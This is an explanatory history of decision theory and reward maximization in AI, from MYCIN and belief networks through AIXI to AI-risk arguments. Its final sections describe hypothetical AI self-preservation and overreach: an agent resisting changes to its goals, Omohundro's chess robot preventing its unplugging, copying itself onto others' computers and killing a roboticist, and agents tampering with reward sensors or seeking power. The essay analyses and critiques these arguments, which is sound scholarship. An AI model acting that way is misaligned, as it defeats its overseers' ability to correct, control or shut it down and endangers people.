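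These were exceptions. Feldman and Sproull described AI and decision theory as basically competing approaches, and they didn't think utilities would help everywhere. For example, a theorem-proving program may not need the shortest proof, in which case all its successful plans are equally good.

### Certainty factors and the return of probability

Probabilistic programs had an early success in medical diagnosis. *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems* (Henrion, Breese and Horvitz, 1991) reports that a program by de Dombal and colleagues diagnosed acute abdominal pain correctly in over 90 percent of cases, while expert physicians averaged 65 to 80 percent. Even so, AI researchers lost interest in such programs in the early 1970s.

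One reason was the number of probabilities required. Ten diseases that may each be present or absent can occur in 1,024 combinations. If there are also ten possible symptoms, a fully general program needs more than a million probabilities. Programmers reduced this to 109 by assuming that each patient has exactly one disease and that, given the disease, the symptoms are independent. Critics thought these assumptions too crude, and the method became known as "idiot's Bayes".

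MYCIN, a program for diagnosing bacterial infections, stored medical knowledge as if-then rules. Each rule had a certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1 indicating how much the evidence should raise or lower belief in the conclusion. MYCIN's developers meant these factors as an approximation to probability, which they considered out of reach.

Certainty factors left out how common each disease was. Heckerman, in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (2013, first published in the 1980s), showed how to translate them into probabilistic terms. In his translation, a certainty factor of 0.7 multiplies the odds of a disease by 3⅓. MYCIN would treat two diseases with that certainty factor alike, even if the probability of one rose from 10 percent to 27 percent and the other from 0.1 percent to only 0.33 percent.

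The rules were also applied one at a time, but how strongly one piece of evidence supports a conclusion can depend on the other evidence. Someone who sneezes may have a cold or an allergy. If a cat then walks in, an allergy becomes more likely and a cold less likely, even though the cat has no direct bearing on colds. A rule that treats sneezing as evidence of a cold has no natural way to account for the cat.

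In 1985 Peter Cheeseman argued in "In Defense of Probability" that AI did not need substitutes for probability. Many researchers had rejected probability because they took it to mean a frequency, which takes a lot of data to estimate. Cheeseman treated it as a degree of belief, as Ramsey and Savage had.

Judea Pearl and others made this practical with belief networks, which are diagrams with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly influences. Here the arrows run from the cat to the allergy, and from both the allergy and the cold to the sneezing. The programmer supplies a probability for each variable given the ones that point to it, and multiplying these gives the probability of any complete situation. This takes eight numbers instead of 15, and the saving grows quickly in larger networks.

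Suppose a cold and an allergy attack each have a 10 percent chance, and a person sneezes only if at least one is present. Hearing a sneeze raises the chance of a cold to 53 percent. Then seeing a cat, which by itself would raise the chance of an allergy attack to 90 percent, lowers the chance of a cold back to 11 percent.

An influence diagram adds decisions and a utility to such a network. In an example from Henrion and colleagues, a heart patient must decide whether to have an imaging test and whether to have bypass surgery. The utility depends on the length and quality of the patient's life and on the cost. A program can use the diagram to find the decisions with the highest expected utility.

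Horvitz, Breese and Henrion (1988) made the general case for decision theory to AI researchers in *Decision Theory in Expert Systems and Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI and decision science had common roots, and that the newer diagrams were expressive and practical enough to make decision theory worth reconsidering.

### What Pathfinder tested

Researchers compared several of these methods on one task using Pathfinder, a program for diagnosing diseases of the lymph nodes. It covered more than 60 diseases and 130 features (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, *Toward Normative Expert Systems*, 1992). The task is hard even for doctors. In one study of almost 9,000 lymphoma cases, specialists had to change as many as 65 percent of general pathologists' diagnoses of certain diseases.

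The team started with logical rules and then tried a form of Dempster–Shafer theory, which can assign support to a group of diseases without dividing it among them. Later they switched the program to idiot's Bayes without telling their medical expert, who soon exclaimed that its diagnoses had improved. They had reinterpreted the existing numbers as probabilities without collecting new ones. *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (Heckerman 2013, first published in the 1980s) confirmed the advantage in a formal test.

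A later version used a network to represent how features depend on each other. It contained more than 14,000 probabilities, and its diagnoses were at least as accurate as the expert's. By 1992 about 200 pathologists were using a commercial program based on Pathfinder.

This result is good evidence for using probability, but much weaker evidence for maximizing utility. The team took its utilities from one person, the pathologist Bharat Nathwani, who would pay about $20 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death. If he would also pay $100 to avoid two weeks of antibiotics, the antibiotics were as bad as a five-in-a-million chance of death. But replacing one patient's utilities with another's could significantly change the recommended diagnosis, so the team had the program list the probabilities and leave the diagnosis to people.

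Pathfinder used expected utility to suggest which feature to examine next. But a much cruder utility function, which assigned 1 for correctly telling benign diseases from malignant ones and 0 for failing to, often produced similar suggestions.

Heckerman and colleagues also defended decision theory with von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and the money pump. By their own account, they looked into the theory after the success of the simple Bayesian version surprised them, so the consistency argument helped justify a method that was already working.

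### Planning with probabilities and utilities

The change reached planning in the 1990s. Haddawy (1999), in *Introduction to This Special Issue*, describes a surge of interest in Bayesian decision theory among AI researchers over the previous five years. Planners increasingly treated their problems as Markov decision processes, whose solution is a policy instead of a fixed sequence of steps. A policy specifies in advance what the monkey should do if the box collapses.

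As with Bellman's dynamic programming, the difficulty was the number of states. Feldman and Sproull had already warned that this could make even very simple problems unmanageable. Part of the solution came from older planners such as STRIPS, which described each action by listing only the facts it changes. Belief networks similarly record only direct influences. Researchers used descriptions like these to avoid listing every state.

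The utility model could also represent the logical goals it replaced. If every state that meets a goal has a utility of 1 and every other state has 0, a plan's expected utility is its probability of reaching the goal. A planner could keep its old goals and still handle actions with uncertain outcomes, which made the change easier to accept.

However, Doyle and Thomason (1999) note in *Background to Qualitative Decision Theory* that traditional decision theory has no formal way to express a goal. In their example, a man tells a financial planner that he wants to retire at 60. He is partly worried about his health, and a good adviser might question the goal after hearing more. The stated goal is clearly a poor summary of what he wants, but people usually give instructions as goals, so someone still has to work out the utilities behind them.

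### The rational agent becomes the textbook definition

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, organized the field around the rational agent, which takes the action it expects to do best on some measure of performance, given what it has perceived and what it already knows. The book presented search, logic, planning and learning, which had often seemed like separate subjects, as different ways of building this agent, so students learned the idea before any particular technique.

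In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell later called this framework the "standard model" of AI and proposed changing it so that machines would be uncertain about their objectives. He writes that rationality prevailed over imitating human thought as the field took shape. This seems to conflict with his and Subramanian's account, in which logical goals came first. The two accounts are compatible only if "rationality" means choosing actions that should achieve one's objectives, which covers both STRIPS and utility maximizers. Planning researchers adopted expected utility in the strict sense much later.

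### Moving the maximizing to the designer

One objection to the textbook definition is that, except in simple problems, no machine can work out the best action in time. Chess programmers had faced this problem from the start.

In 1991 Russell and Eric Wefald proposed judging an agent's program instead of its individual choices. An agent is "bounded-optimal" if no other program that its hardware can run would do better at its task. Russell and Subramanian developed the idea using a mail-sorting machine, which must read each letter's address and send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives, or it will jam.

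Suppose the machine can read addresses in three ways. The times and values are from one of Russell and Subramanian's examples.

| Method | Time needed | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2 seconds | 0.2 |
| Medium | 5 seconds | 0.5 |
| Slow | 7 seconds | 0.7 |

A perfectly rational machine that receives a letter every six seconds would instantly take the action with the highest expected utility for each one. No real machine can do this, because reading takes time. A machine that always computed the best available answer would use the slow reading method and jam when the next letter arrived six seconds later.

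Good's Type II rationality, which takes the time spent thinking into account, doesn't fully solve the problem, because the machine has to choose a method for each letter and choosing also takes time. If choosing takes two seconds, only four are left, and the machine has to use the fast method, for a value of 0.2. A designer who compares the methods beforehand can install the medium one, and the resulting bounded-optimal program gets 0.5 from every letter.

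The designer's calculation also works when the deadline is uncertain. Suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds, and the machine then acts on the best answer it has. The fast method has an 80 percent chance of finishing before the letter arrives, so its expected value is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The expected value is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the medium method and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for the slow one. Running the fast method and then the medium one also gives 0.25, because the benefit of an early answer exactly offsets the delay to the better one.

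The machine does none of this arithmetic while it sorts. Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as part of the designer's problem and say the agent need not contain one. This answers the objection about computing time, but it also weakens what the theory implies about machines. For a cheap chip that controls a heater, the bounded-optimal program might well be an ordinary thermostat, in which case the designer would have maximized expected utility by building a regulator.

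Finding the best program can also be much harder than in the mail example. Russell and Subramanian consider a chess computer with eight megabytes of memory, which could hold any of about 2^67,000,000 programs, and they had not identified the best one. They could prove results for machines that choose from a short list of methods. For harder cases they proposed a weaker standard, which a program meets if, on a computer faster by some fixed factor, it would match the best program running on the original computer.

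Even this standard assumes that the designer knows which situations the machine will face, how likely they are and how much each result is worth. The designer of a mail-sorting machine can reasonably specify all three. For other tasks, the designer faces the same trouble that Savage had with his small worlds and RAND's analysts had with their bombers.

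## AIXI and intelligence defined as reward maximization

Reinforcement learning lets a designer use rewards to tell a machine what each result is worth, without writing out a utility function in advance. Harry Klopf promoted reward-seeking learning in the early 1970s. In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, named its guiding assumption the reward hypothesis, which is that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximizing the expected total of a reward signal. The hypothesis is about how to describe goals, not whether a system trained with rewards comes to seek reward.

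*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) combines the reward hypothesis with McCarthy's description of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". If achieving goals means maximizing reward, then intelligence is the ability to maximize reward, and anyone who builds a good enough reward maximizer has built AI.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't justify defining intelligence as reward maximization. An agent with absurd beliefs can satisfy all four axioms and fail at everything it tries, so the theorem doesn't establish how capable a consistent agent is. It also concerns utility, which scores a whole outcome, while rewards arrive one step at a time. Yang and Wang (2020), in *An Overview of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Game Theoretical Perspective*, use the theorem to justify reward maximization and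 treat "utility" and "reward" as interchangeable. One can always turn a utility function into rewards by making the reward after each step equal to the change in utility, but that reward may then depend on everything that happened before it, which ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't allow.

### Building AIXI

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reward maximizer, in 2000. His *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) begins with what he calls a cybernetic system, a control circuit with an input, an output and an internal state, which is broad enough to include a thermostat. The agent and its environment are both such systems, and they are symmetrical until Hutter adds a reward to the agent's input and makes maximizing it the agent's task. A thermostat does not fit this narrower description. Hutter explains that he adds the reward because people will eventually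 be the agent's environment, and they want to dictate what is good and bad.

If the agent knows exactly how the environment will respond to every action, it can work through every possible course of action and choose the one with the largest total reward. If it knows only the probabilities of the responses, it can build a tree like Shannon's for chess, but with an average over the environment's responses in place of the opponent's best reply. Hutter says this part is unremarkable and cites von Neumann and Morgenstern, and Bellman, for it, which makes explicit an influence of decision theory that is hard to trace in much early AI. Unlike the usual Markov decision process, Hutter's version treats the agent's complete history as its state, so the agent can handle environments in which the distant past matters.

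The last stage removes the assumption that the agent knows the probabilities. Hutter took the solution from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, published in 1964. The agent considers every computer program that could be producing what it sees, discards those that contradict its history, and gives each remaining program a weight of 2^(−L), where L is the program's length in bits. This is the chance of writing the program by tossing a coin for each bit. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simpler explanations count for more.

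For example, suppose an agent has two levers and has pulled only the left one, which has given a reward of 1 every time. Two of the programs that fit this history differ on the right lever. In the shorter program it gives no reward, and in the other, which is two bits longer, it gives a reward of 3. The shorter program therefore has four times the weight. If no other programs fit the history, the probabilities would be 80 and 20 percent.

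In this example, the left lever always gives a reward of 1, while the right lever has a 0.2 probability of giving 3 on every pull and a 0.8 probability of giving nothing on every pull. With one pull left, the agent should choose the left lever, because the right one has an expected reward of only 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. With three pulls left, it should try the right lever and switch to the left if it gets nothing. This plan has an expected total reward of 0.8 × (0 + 1 + 1) + 0.2 × (3 + 3 + 3) = 3.4, compared with 3 for staying on the left. The agent experiments when doing so raises its expected total reward, without needing a separate rule for exploration.

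In slightly simplified notation, AIXI chooses its action in cycle *k* by

aₖ = arg maxₐₖ Σₑₖ … maxₐₘ Σₑₘ (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σₚ 2^(−ℓ(p))

- *k* is the present cycle and *m* the last one the agent plans for.
- aₖ is the action in cycle *k*, and eₖ is what the agent then perceives, which consists of an observation and a reward rₖ.
- "arg max" picks the action that makes the rest of the formula largest.
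- Each Σₑ adds up the possible perceptions in one cycle, and each later "max" assumes that the agent will again choose its best action.
- *p* is any program that would produce all the perceptions from the first cycle to cycle *m* if the agent took the corresponding actions, and ℓ(p) is its length in bits.

Dividing the last sum by a constant that doesn't affect the choice gives the probability of the perceptions. The formula is therefore expected-utility maximization, with total reward as the utility.

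With AIXI, the designer does not need to specify which situations the machine will face or how likely they are. But no computer can run it, because no algorithm can find all the programs that fit a history. Hutter also described a version limited to programs of length *l* that run for time *t* in each cycle. Its computing time is proportional to *t* × 2^*l*, and for programs of 100 bits, 2^*l* is about 10^30.

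Even with unlimited computing power, an agent can't succeed in every environment. Hutter imagines two environments in which the first action sends the agent permanently to heaven, where every reward is 1, or to hell, where every reward is 0. The action that leads to heaven in one environment leads to hell in the other, so an agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't be sure of choosing correctly.

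### The Legg–Hutter measure

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter turned the model into a definition of intelligence. They collected definitions of human intelligence, mostly by psychologists, and summed up their common features: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." To make this precise, they needed a way to tell an agent its goal. Building the goal in would limit each agent to one goal, and explaining it in words would exclude dogs and cats. They chose a reward signal because it requires no language and can represent any task.

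Their measure of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every computable environment μ whose total reward can't exceed 1. V(π, μ) is agent π's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

Consider two environments, each lasting ten rounds, in which an agent presses left or right. One pays 0.1 for every press of the left button. The other, similar to one of Legg and Hutter's examples, pays 0.1 whenever the agent presses a different button from last time. Suppose their complexities are 3 and 5 bits, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. (Realistic figures would be much larger.)

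| Agent | Reward where left pays | Reward where switching pays | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses left | 1.0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Alternates, starting with left | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.091 |

The inflexible agent scores higher because it does perfectly in the simpler environment. An agent that learns can beat both with a total of 0.153. It presses left once, keeps pressing left if that earns a reward, and otherwise alternates. Legg and Hutter give the chess computer Deep Blue a very low score because it excels in one complex environment but fails in simple ones.

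AIXI's highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure isn't independent evidence that AIXI is intelligent, because they developed the measure from Hutter's earlier ranking of agents by the reward AIXI's own equations would expect them to get. Likewise, if intelligence means success at maximizing reward, then "a more intelligent machine will be a better maximizer" is true by definition and doesn't describe how any particular machine works.

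Like AIXI, the measure cannot be computed exactly, because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity (K), which is not computable. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness tried to build a usable test from it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still treats AIXI as the theoretical upper limit of intelligence.

### Regulators without rewards

Legg and Hutter concluded that if an agent had no goal, or no wish to act on one, its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. A thermostat has a kind of goal, but it is in the device's setting and wiring. If the thermostat receives no reward signal, its total reward is always zero, so the measure gives the same score to a thermostat that holds a room at 20°C and one that lets the room freeze.

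Legg and Hutter can include regulation by having the environment reward it. In one of their illustrations, the reward is 0 for cold, 1 for warm and 0.3 for hot. An ordinary thermostat would do well there but badly in an identical room that rewarded cold, because the thermostat ignores the reward. An agent that reliably keeps its own target therefore scores far lower on their measure than one that can adopt whatever target the reward sets.

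*Reward is enough* (Silver et al., 2021) similarly describes a squirrel as maximizing a cumulative reward such as satiation. An agent that maximizes cumulative satiation has a reason to store food even when it is full, whereas a thermostat at its setpoint does nothing. Squirrels do bury nuts, so the description may suit them better than it suits a thermostat. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes dropping the reward hypothesis as a general assumption and studying reward maximizers as a special case of agents, an approach it connects with Wiener's cybernetics.

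### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. Suppose that on a different computer the switching environment takes 3 bits to describe and the left-button environment takes 5. The agent that always presses left now scores 0.031 and the one that alternates scores 0.128, which reverses their order.

Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the reference machine can reorder agents. They reply that the change alters the weights by at most a constant factor, and they expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the reference machine is simple. The constant-factor limit does little to prevent reordering, because the constant can be large, and a factor of four was enough to reorder the agents in this example.

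Whether AIXI learns to perform optimally depends on its starting weights, as Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015. Legg and Hutter had earlier written that it does so wherever a general agent could. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes Leike and Hutter's example of a "dogmatic prior", under which the agent strongly believes that departing from a certain policy will bring zero reward forever. Suppose that policy earns 0.1 per cycle and another would earn 1. If the agent is 95 percent sure that switching will bring zero reward forever, it expects only 0.05 per cycle from switching, so it never switches and never finds out that it was wrong.

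The usual remedy is to add exploration. In Thompson sampling, for instance, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. But an agent that does this does not always take the action with the highest expected reward.

A more basic objection is to the preference for simplicity itself. Legg and Hutter defend it with a question from intelligence tests. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses their idea of judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. Some weighting is unavoidable, since nobody can weight infinitely many environments equally, but that doesn't justify weighting them by simplicity.

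### The agent's place in the world

In Hutter's model the agent and the environment are separate machines, and neither has access to the other's working memory. A real computer is part of its environment, where people can read its memory, change its program or cut its power. AIXI is not computable and considers only computable environments, so none of its hypotheses can accurately describe a world that contains it.

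Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) lists questions that arise when an agent is part of the world, such as how it should value extra computing power and what it should do if other agents can predict it. He proposes agents that learn models of both themselves and their environment.

The reward signal is also part of the world the agent acts in. Legg and Hutter admit that their framework would become meaningless if an agent controlled its own rewards, since the perfect agent would give itself the maximum, which they compare to taking drugs. They therefore place the system that issues rewards outside the agent. This works in a mathematical definition, but in practice the reward would come from a sensor, a wire or a person, and a capable agent might find a way to tamper with any of these. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*,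 write that AIXI would arguably seek power, even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they gave it.

Hibbard proposes to prevent self-deception by calculating utility from the agent's model of the world instead of directly from its inputs. An agent whose goal is a warm room would then gain nothing by holding a match to the thermometer, because its model would still represent the room as cold. But an agent whose goal is to satisfy people might change them so that they are easier to satisfy. Hibbard therefore suggests judging each outcome by the values people hold at a different time from the outcome. Under both proposals the agent still maximizes utility, but utility is defined differently, and both depend on the agent having an accurate model.

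### Goals that rewards cannot express

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) tests the reward hypothesis for the usual kind of reward, which depends only on the current state and action, and sometimes the next state. It identifies simple tasks that no such reward can capture, such as crossing a grid by always moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

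Another of their examples has the same structure as this one, in which a robot goes back and forth between a kitchen and a bedroom. It should play music in one room and the news in the other, and either arrangement is acceptable. Suppose the rewards for each acceptable arrangement add up to 10. Together the two arrangements use four rewards, one for music and one for news in each room, which total 20. Playing music in both rooms and playing the news in both rooms use the same four rewards, so their totals also add up to 20. At least one of these unacceptable arrangements is therefore worth 10 or more, and the robot has no reason to avoid it.

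Such cases are not rare. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies, mostly for environments with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some of the sets could not be expressed with any reward. They also gave an efficient method for finding a suitable reward or showing that none exists.

The robot's problem disappears if its state records what it played in the last room. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that temporal logic, a language for stating what must happen over time, can express this kind of preference without such a record. But temporal logic cannot express some other preferences that ordinary rewards can.

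Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly when the hypothesis holds. Goals must satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and a fifth, which limits how earlier events can affect preferences about later ones. Suppose there is no discounting and a coin flip decides between two histories. If the same event must be added to the start of one of them, the fifth axiom requires that the agent not care which. The robot's task violates this axiom because what the robot should play in the bedroom depends on what it played in the kitchen.

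Goals with constraints can violate the original axioms. Suppose a taxi company wants the highest profit it can get with an average safety score of at least zero. Fast driving earns a profit of 1 and scores −1 for safety, while slow driving earns 0 and scores +1. The company prefers a coin flip between fast and slow to driving fast for certain, because only the coin flip meets the safety rule. Mixing each option equally with slow driving turns the coin flip into a quarter chance of driving fast, with an average profit of 0.25, and turns certain fast driving into a half chance, with an average profit of 0.5. Both mixtures meet the safety rule, so the company now prefers the more profitable one, and this reversal violates the independence axiom.

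The result therefore settles the hypothesis only for people who accept the axioms. Anyone who thinks the taxi company's rule is a good goal can treat it as a counterexample, while a defender of the axioms will say that the company should trade safety off against its other goals. Another option is to use several reward signals. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several signals can always pick out any chosen set of deterministic policies, which a single reward sometimes can't. But Bowling and colleagues point out that this extra flexibility requires violating at least one of the axioms.

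### Replacing reward with utility

Wyeth and Hutter generalize AIXI so that it no longer needs rewards. Their agent maximizes the expected value of a utility function over its whole history of actions and perceptions. One reason they give for the change is that reward was a natural choice when reinforcement learning looked like the most promising route to AI, whereas developers now train leading systems mainly to predict text, and reinforcement learning has a smaller but still important role.

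The new agent could handle the robot's task because its utility function can depend on the past. It could not adopt the taxi company's goal, since it still maximizes an expected value and so obeys the independence axiom. It could still gain by fooling its own sensors if its utility depended on their readings.

With some utility functions, an agent has no best policy. Suppose it can press a button once, and pressing it in cycle *t* is worth 1 − 1/*t*, while never pressing it is worth nothing. Whichever cycle the agent chooses, pressing one cycle later would be better. Wyeth and Hutter rule out such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which means roughly that events far enough in the future make almost no difference to utility.

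Their generalization also exposes an ambiguity in the original AIXI. Some of the programs it considers stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. The missing output can be read as the agent's death or as ignorance about what comes next. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a risky action gives 2 but has a 50 percent chance of ending the output before the reward arrives. Successive rewards are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so always choosing the safe action has a total value of 1.

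If the end of the output means death, always taking the risk is worth only ⅔. If it means ignorance, Wyeth and Hutter consider having the agent assume the lowest possible rewards. The lowest reward in this example is 1, so always taking the risk is then worth 4/3, and the agent should do so. They know of no strong argument that the end of the output means death, and they concede that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst.

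## How the maximizer became the model for AI risk

In the 2000s, writers on AI risk combined expected-utility maximization with the idea of machines far more intelligent than people, two ideas that Good had largely kept apart. The fourth explanation for the maximizer's success is that a utility function can represent almost any goal, so it suited writers who had to reason about machines that nobody had built and whose goals nobody knew.

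### Paperclips and top goals

The field's best-known example, from Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), did not rely on expected utility. Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, warned against assuming that a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field, would have human motives. He imagined one whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If programmers built such a machine by mistake, it would turn the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories, and it would resist any attempt to change its goal.

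Bostrom argued that an agent whose top goal is X would resist switching to goal Y if it believed the switch would make X less likely, because it would judge the switch by its effect on X. The argument requires an agent that can compare how likely X is under different choices, but it doesn't require a utility function or any axioms. Bostrom limited it to machines with a clearly identified top goal. He thought people might not have one, but he recommended building machines that do, because a friendly machine of this kind would stay friendly.

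The paperclip machine is a maximizer because its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, which no number of paperclips can satisfy. A machine whose top goal was to keep 1,000 paperclips in a drawer would have the same reason to resist a change of goal, but its goal would be a setpoint rather than a maximum.

Bostrom cited *Creating Friendly AI*, a long work that Eliezer Yudkowsky first published in 2001, for the idea that the top goal should be friendliness. Yudkowsky, who later became one of the most influential writers on AI risk, also began with goal systems. He argued that selfishness is a product of evolution, which suggests that a machine need not be selfish. Bostrom's paper gives no reason to think that a machine would acquire a clear top goal if its designers hadn't given it one.

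### Omohundro's argument

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro offered a reason. Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, argued that self-improvement makes systems converge on a design that comes from von Neumann's work in economics. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, which appeared in a conference volume in 2008, applied the argument to sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design". It has seven steps:

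1. An intelligent system pursues a goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it.
2. Those actions can include changing its own software and hardware. A better algorithm helps for the rest of the system's working life, so the system has a reason to improve itself.
3. A careless change could alter its goals, so the system has a reason to study itself first and to make its goals explicit.
4. In doing so it finds inconsistent preferences that waste resources, and it removes them.
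5. The limit of this process is an agent that maximizes expected utility, with its goals written as a utility function.
6. That agent protects its utility function, because a future version with different goals would not serve the present ones.
7. It also protects itself, acquires resources, uses them more efficiently and looks for new ways to increase its utility.

Steps 4 and 5 contain the prediction that the system will become a maximizer, and steps 6 and 7 derive its behavior from that prediction. Omohundro called the resulting tendencies "drives". He expected them to appear unless a designer gave the system goals that opposed them.

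His example of an inconsistent preference is a person who would rather be in San Francisco than Palo Alto, in Berkeley than San Francisco, and in Palo Alto than Berkeley. This person drives in a circle, using up time and energy, and ends up where the trip began. The preferences have the same structure as Mr. S.'s preferences among his three job offers, but here the person wastes resources without anyone exploiting the inconsistency.

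Von Neumann and Savage had started from axioms that a rational person was supposed to accept. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, granted that it is hard to argue that an AI with a complicated history would obey any particular axioms. He thought it more convincing to show that an agent that breaks them loses some of the space, time, matter or usable energy it needs for everything else. Marschak had used the theory to tell businessmen what they should do, while Omohundro used it to predict what a machine would turn itself into.

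He illustrated the difference between evolution and self-improvement with a bird that lived near his family's car. The bird mistook its reflection in the shiny bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours, coming back every day for a month. If its ancestors had lived among such bumpers, natural selection would have favored birds that ignored them. But evolution corrects only mistakes that come up, while a self-improving machine could look for its weaknesses before anything had exposed them.

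In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) added that the machine would make a repair only if it did not take too many resources. If a circular preference wastes one unit of energy a day and removing it takes 100 units, a machine that expects to run for ten years should remove it, but one that expects to run for a month should not. Critics question whether a machine with inconsistent preferences would face enough pressure to make all these repairs.

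The first step assumes more than it may seem to. A system with a single all-or-nothing goal, like those of the early planners, already maximizes expected utility by taking the action most likely to succeed, even before it improves itself. Steps 4 and 5 add to the argument only if the system has several goals, or goals it can achieve to different degrees. Omohundro's example was a robot that plays both chess and checkers and must decide how much each matters. The argument doesn't cover an ordinary thermostat, because a thermostat doesn't compare actions.

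### The chess robot

Omohundro's main example was a chess robot whose utility is the total number of games it wins. If somebody unplugs the robot, it wins no more games, so it has a reason to prevent this. More computers would help it play better, so it has a reason to break into other people's machines and copy itself onto them. Most matter and energy are in space, so it might build a spaceship. Omohundro (2013) added in *Rational agents have universal drives* that if the robot expected a roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, it would have a reason to kill that person, because nothing in its utility function counts against murder.

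Unlike the programs of Shannon and Samuel, Omohundro's robot can represent its own plug and act on the world beyond the board.

The example also depends on what the utility function counts. Suppose the robot plays 1,000 games a year and wins 900 of them.

| What the robot maximizes | Unplugged after 1 year | Unplugged after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Total wins | 900 | 9,000 |
| Percentage of games won | 90 | 90 |

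The robot that counts total wins gains a great deal by staying plugged in. The one that counts its win percentage gains nothing, though it might still take over other computers if they would raise its score to 95 percent. Both maximize expected utility, so the drive toward self-protection follows from the axioms only if the agent also has a goal it can serve better by lasting longer. Omohundro believed that most goals are like this, which is plausible for a machine with work still to do, but he did not measure how common such goals are among those designers would choose.

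He also described three exceptions to the rule that an agent protects its utility function. First, an agent might have a peculiar utility function that rewards changing what is stored in its own memory. Second, if storing the function took up a lot of space, an agent might delete parts it never expected to use. Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, suggested the third, in which an agent gives itself a desire for revenge and lets its enemies see the change. The enemies might then leave the agent alone, because they would believe it would take revenge even when that left it worse off.

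Most of the drives require only that an agent prefer more success to less. Multiplying by probabilities makes a difference, however, to a safeguard Omohundro had proposed, a utility function that included a goal of shutting down after a set time. According to Bayesian Investor Blog (2008), Shulman pointed out that the AI would also consider the small chance that physics is different from how it appears, and the utilities that might then be available.

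Suppose the machine's ordinary work before the deadline has a utility of 100. The machine also assigns a one-in-a-million probability to the possibility that time works in some unknown way that would let it do work with a utility of a billion. Pursuing that possibility has an expected utility of 1,000, so the machine abandons its ordinary work. A system that ignored very unlikely possibilities would not have this problem.

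### Yudkowsky's version

Yudkowsky made his own case in Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, which borrows Omohundro's example of a circle of cities and has the traveler waste time on taxi rides. He began with a fair objection, asking why an AI would care that expected utility is in all the textbooks.

One of his examples is Robert, a hospital administrator with $100 million to spend, who wants only to save as many lives as possible. A liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one life. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. If Robert pays for the transplant and turns down ten such machines, he saves one person when the same money could have saved 30. An administrator who makes no such mistakes will act as if he had put a consistent price on a life, even if he would be horrified to name one. The exception is when an option costs more than what remains of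 his budget.

This example assumes that Robert is trying to maximize something, so it can't show that he should. In another example, which assumes less, Alice starts with eight apples and an orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, and another orange for three apples. She now has five apples and an orange. If she wants apples at all, she has lost three of them for nothing, however much she values each fruit.

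Yudkowsky's conclusion about machines is more cautious than Omohundro's. He accepted that perfect consistency usually requires too much computation. But he argued that if a machine is much more capable than people, it will look consistent to them because they won't be able to spot the mistakes it still makes. This claim is about how an observer can best predict the machine, much like Dennett's advice to someone playing a chess computer, and it leaves open what is inside the machine. Yudkowsky called expected utility the one obvious candidate for an "interim answer" about what an advanced AI would look like by default. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Bales names Omohundro and Yudkowsky as the inspiration for the argument that advanced AI will behave as if it maximized expected utility.

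### Instrumental convergence

In 2012 Bostrom generalized Omohundro's idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. In the version quoted by the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, the thesis is that certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, and that this is true of many different goals in many different situations.

The thesis refers to goals and the chances of achieving them, not to utility functions, consistent preferences or maximizing. It applies even to a thermostat's goal, since a spare battery would make the room more likely to stay at 20°C, but a thermostat will never try to get one. To predict behavior from the thesis, one must also assume that the agent looks for ways to achieve its goals.

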